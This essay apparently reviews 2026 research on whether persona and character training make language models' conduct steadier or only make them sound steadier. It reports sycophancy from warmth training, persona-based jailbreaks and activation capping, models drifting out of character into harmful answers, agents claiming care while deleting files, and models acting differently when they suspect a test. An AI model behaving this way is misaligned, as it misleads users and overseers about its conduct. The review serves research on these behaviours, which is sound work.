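The implicit-bias result was that a model's answers tended to be more stereotyped in runs where its self-description expressed a stronger intention to categorise people without bias. The behaviour was almost perfectly reproducible, so users could learn it, but only by ignoring the self-description, which would mislead them.

Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across conversations. Of the other nine models, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no positive link even within one conversation. The researchers then tried to restore the link by giving each model 30 different characters. Self-reports became steadier in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but none of the nine gained a positive link. The correlation rose only to .09 for sycophancy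 and fell to .38 for honesty.

In the experiment, the models' statements became steadier without a matching gain in their conduct, as we would expect if the persona hid unsteady behaviour. But these characters came from a prompt rather than training. Maiya and colleagues found that trained characters are harder to dislodge, so training might bring a model's conduct into line with its words where a prompt fails. It might also make the words steadier still without changing the conduct. The experiment is a reason to look for hiding in trained models, but it can't establish that it happens there.

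A weak correlation between a model's self-reports and its behaviour also doesn't prove that the behaviour is unsteady. If a model never gives in to pressure, whatever character it is playing, there is no variation in its behaviour for the self-reports to predict.

*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, compared characters' decisions with those the same model made without the persona. A model could describe its character accurately in an interview and still decide as it would have without the persona. How well a character's traits came across had almost no relation to how much the persona changed decisions (the rank correlations lay between −.22 and .09). But when a persona called for crossing a line, five of the six models followed it at 79 to 87% of decision points. Where the persona doesn't change decisions, a user would do better to learn the underlying model's habits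 than the character's.

### Training that reaches past the voice

How much a character affects beyond the way a model talks seems to depend on how developers train it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical people such as Darwin, who believed some things that science has since rejected, using 300 in-character answers for each person. The models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time. The researchers then put one of the period's false beliefs into the conversation as the model's own statement and replied that many experts disagreed. The models stood by the belief only 14% of the time.

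The figure was 62% with the fuller method that Maiya and colleagues developed. When answering a related question, these models also reasoned from the belief 70% of the time, compared with about 35% after the simpler training. A model can therefore keep its character's name almost perfectly and still abandon the character's beliefs when first challenged. The test used belief in the ether, which nobody wants an assistant to defend, and it measured what models said, so it is only indirect evidence about actions such as deleting files.

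Other evidence counts against a general split between what models say and what they do. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models learned the reactions of an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The beliefs behind those reactions carried over to other roles at 44 to 88% of their original strength and changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. The effect varied, and models that learned to believe they were unlovable expected only slightly worse treatment from others. Putting a belief in the prompt reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so even a prompt can sometimes change what a model does as well as how it describes itself.

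### What warmth can conceal

Persona training may also change a model's behaviour in ways that the persona makes harder to notice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its content. They trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies, then asked them questions with definite answers, including medical ones.

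The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, so the warm models were also more sycophantic.

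A patient's sadness doesn't change which drug treats an infection, so by the definition used here, the training made the models less stable as well as less accurate, while making them sound friendlier. This doesn't fully show that a steady persona hid unsteady behaviour, because the researchers didn't measure whether the tone became more uniform or whether people trusted the warm models more. But a user who took a kind, attentive reply as a sign that the model was careful with facts would be most wrong when upset.

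Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Training itself did not cause the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a terse, neutral style, changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

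Brennan and Cheong think that characters described in a prompt may avoid this loss of accuracy, because theirs were very different to talk to but equally accurate. That seems too hopeful as a general rule, since Ibrahim and colleagues also found similar losses when they prompted for warmth, though these were smaller and less consistent. In Brennan and Cheong's own tests, the character affected how complete a factual answer was, and an accurate answer can still mislead if it leaves out a warning.

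Warmth may not always have this drawback. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, though they haven't tested whether that works.

### Conversations that move a model out of character

A model can slip out of its trained character. To measure this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the models' ordinary replies. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual character.

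The researchers then simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another model playing the user for up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This typically happened when the user pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, confided emotional distress or asked for a particular author's voice. How close a reply stayed to the model's usual character depended mainly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation, so a practical question could bring a model back. In one conversation, Qwen played a dealer in insider information and answered every unethical question. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to its usual range and then refused to help with a fake passport in half the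 runs.

The further a model was from its usual character, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of .39 to .52. Distance was not the only factor, since the angel and the demon were about equally far from that character and the demon did more harm.

Lu and colleagues tried to limit the movement with a method they call *activation capping*. At chosen layers of the network, while the model writes, software replaces the activations h with

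h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it has fallen below τ, the formula moves it back up to τ.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get past a model's safety training. Many still worked, because such prompts are very effective without capping. If one succeeded 70% of the time, capping would lower that to about 28%. In a simulated conversation with a user in distress, the uncapped Llama drifted into endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and encouraged contact with other people.

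The cap barely lowered scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers had picked the best of many settings, and some of the others did lower the scores. None of the four tests covers creative writing, where a cap seems most likely to interfere, since asking for an author's voice is one of the things that shifts a model's persona. The experiments also used no frontier or reasoning models and no real users.

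This is mildly reassuring about whether a steady persona can hide unsteady behaviour. Tone and conduct tended to drift together, so users could take a change in tone as a warning, and the cap improved both. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the cap also made a model's decisions more consistent from one run to the next.

Models' personas seem less stable in real coding sessions than in simulated ones. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions between people and coding agents. They tested 23 models on copies of one session, taken at various points, by asking unrelated questions such as the model's favourite programming language. Models typically said they had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length, but might choose Python after the real session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the 23 models scored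 at least 0.3 lower after the real session. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because the simulated one measured activations and *ContextEcho* measured answers to personal questions.

As the models' usual manner declined, their work did not consistently get worse, so their voice was a poor guide to its quality. With the session in their input, they used tools more accurately, probably because the session contained useful information about the task. But in plain chat, they broke formatting instructions more often and wrote longer responses.

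One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored its usual tone in nearly every case tested. A developer might well add such a reminder to a product. The agent would then sound steadier, but users would have no evidence that it made decisions more consistently.

### A test that could separate helping from hiding

To find out whether persona training makes a model's behaviour steadier or only makes it look steadier, researchers would have to measure style, self-report and consequential decisions separately in the same model before and after training. They would also need a control copy trained on the same amount of text in a neutral style, like the terse models in the warmth study.

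A test might use 50 situations unlike anything in the training material. Each would be worded in several ways that shouldn't change the decision, and the agent would face each wording many times. In one situation, the agent has to clear old files. Judges would rate its style from its prose, without seeing what it did. In a separate conversation, the model would estimate how often it asks before deleting. Researchers would read the actual decision from the command log, because an agent can write that it is being careful and delete the files anyway.

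For a yes-or-no decision in one situation, let p_w be the probability that the agent asks when the wording is w, and p̄ the average over the wordings. The total variation then splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w.

The first part of the variance comes from chance and the second from sensitivity to wording. If the agent asks 90% of the time with one wording and 50% with another, the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from chance and 0.04 from wording. With only five runs per wording, chance would add about 0.03 to the estimate for wording, nearly doubling it. Testers would have to correct for this or do many more runs.

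If persona training helps, decisions should become less varied along with style and self-report. If style and self-report become much more uniform but decisions vary as much as before, the persona could hide that variation. Testing whether it actually misleads people would require volunteers to work with the assistant with and without the training and forecast what each version will do. If the persona misleads them, their forecasts for the trained version will be closer to 0 or 100% but further from the true rate. The test should also measure the average decision, because an agent can be perfectly steady by never asking, even when it should.

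Recent models often identify a situation as a possible test, and they may behave differently when they do. Steady decisions in a test are therefore weaker evidence of steady decisions in use than they appear.

Two studies from late 2026 come closest to this design. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models towards "thinking" or "feeling", two poles of the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire, and measured their questionnaire answers and decisions separately. The training changed the models' decisions but barely affected their general ability. In one task, a model chose between a machine with one known past result and a machine with three. The thinking version of Llama 3.2 3B picked the less-tested machine 84% of the time, compared with 31% for the feeling version and 74% for the original.

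Prompting the original model had a different effect, changing its self-description much more than its behaviour, at least on the machine-choice task. Telling it to prefer thinking cut its "feeling" answers on the questionnaire from 63% to 9%, far more than training did, but raised its choice of the less-tested machine by only about 4 points.

The researchers also gave trained models a prompt for the opposite personality and report that 73.9% of 138 effects kept their direction. This is weaker than it sounds because an effect counts as retained no matter how much it shrinks. For example, training towards feeling had reduced how often models chose the less-tested machine by 43 points, but with the opposing prompt the reduction was only 8 points.

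Liu and colleagues told the models the expected payoffs of a set of gambles, which could already be calculated from the odds given. In all four models, the version trained to favour logic and consistency then changed its choices more often than the feeling version did. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed 82.5% of its choices, while the feeling version changed 50%. Perhaps its choices depended more on expected payoffs, which it hadn't calculated beforehand. Whatever the reason, a user who relied on its consistent character would have been surprised. The researchers always had the models choose the most probable next token, so they couldn't measure variation between runs.

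Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models on first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. The target was an exact utility function, −exp(−0.01x) for x dollars, which makes a coin flip between $100 and nothing worth about $38 to the character. Training used only open-ended situations. The tests used menus of gambles with stated odds, followed by other formats, such as embedding the choice in a larger task or having the model act through a tool.

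Across four such changes of format, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, while versions trained directly on the original menus did so 46 to 57% of the time. For the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well as character training or better. Where the character training worked, stated attitudes to risk and choices both moved in the intended direction. This is probably the best evidence so far that a trained character can guide consequential decisions in unfamiliar formats.

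The high figures come from only the best of twelve character descriptions. Gemma 4 31B became too cautious and turned down gambles that the character should have accepted. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, an unrequested change that a user could not have guessed from a character described as careful with resources. Dhoot and colleagues did not measure style or report how often a model changed its choice when they repeated an item. Running each item twenty times in several wordings, on the models before and after training, would provide much of the missing data.
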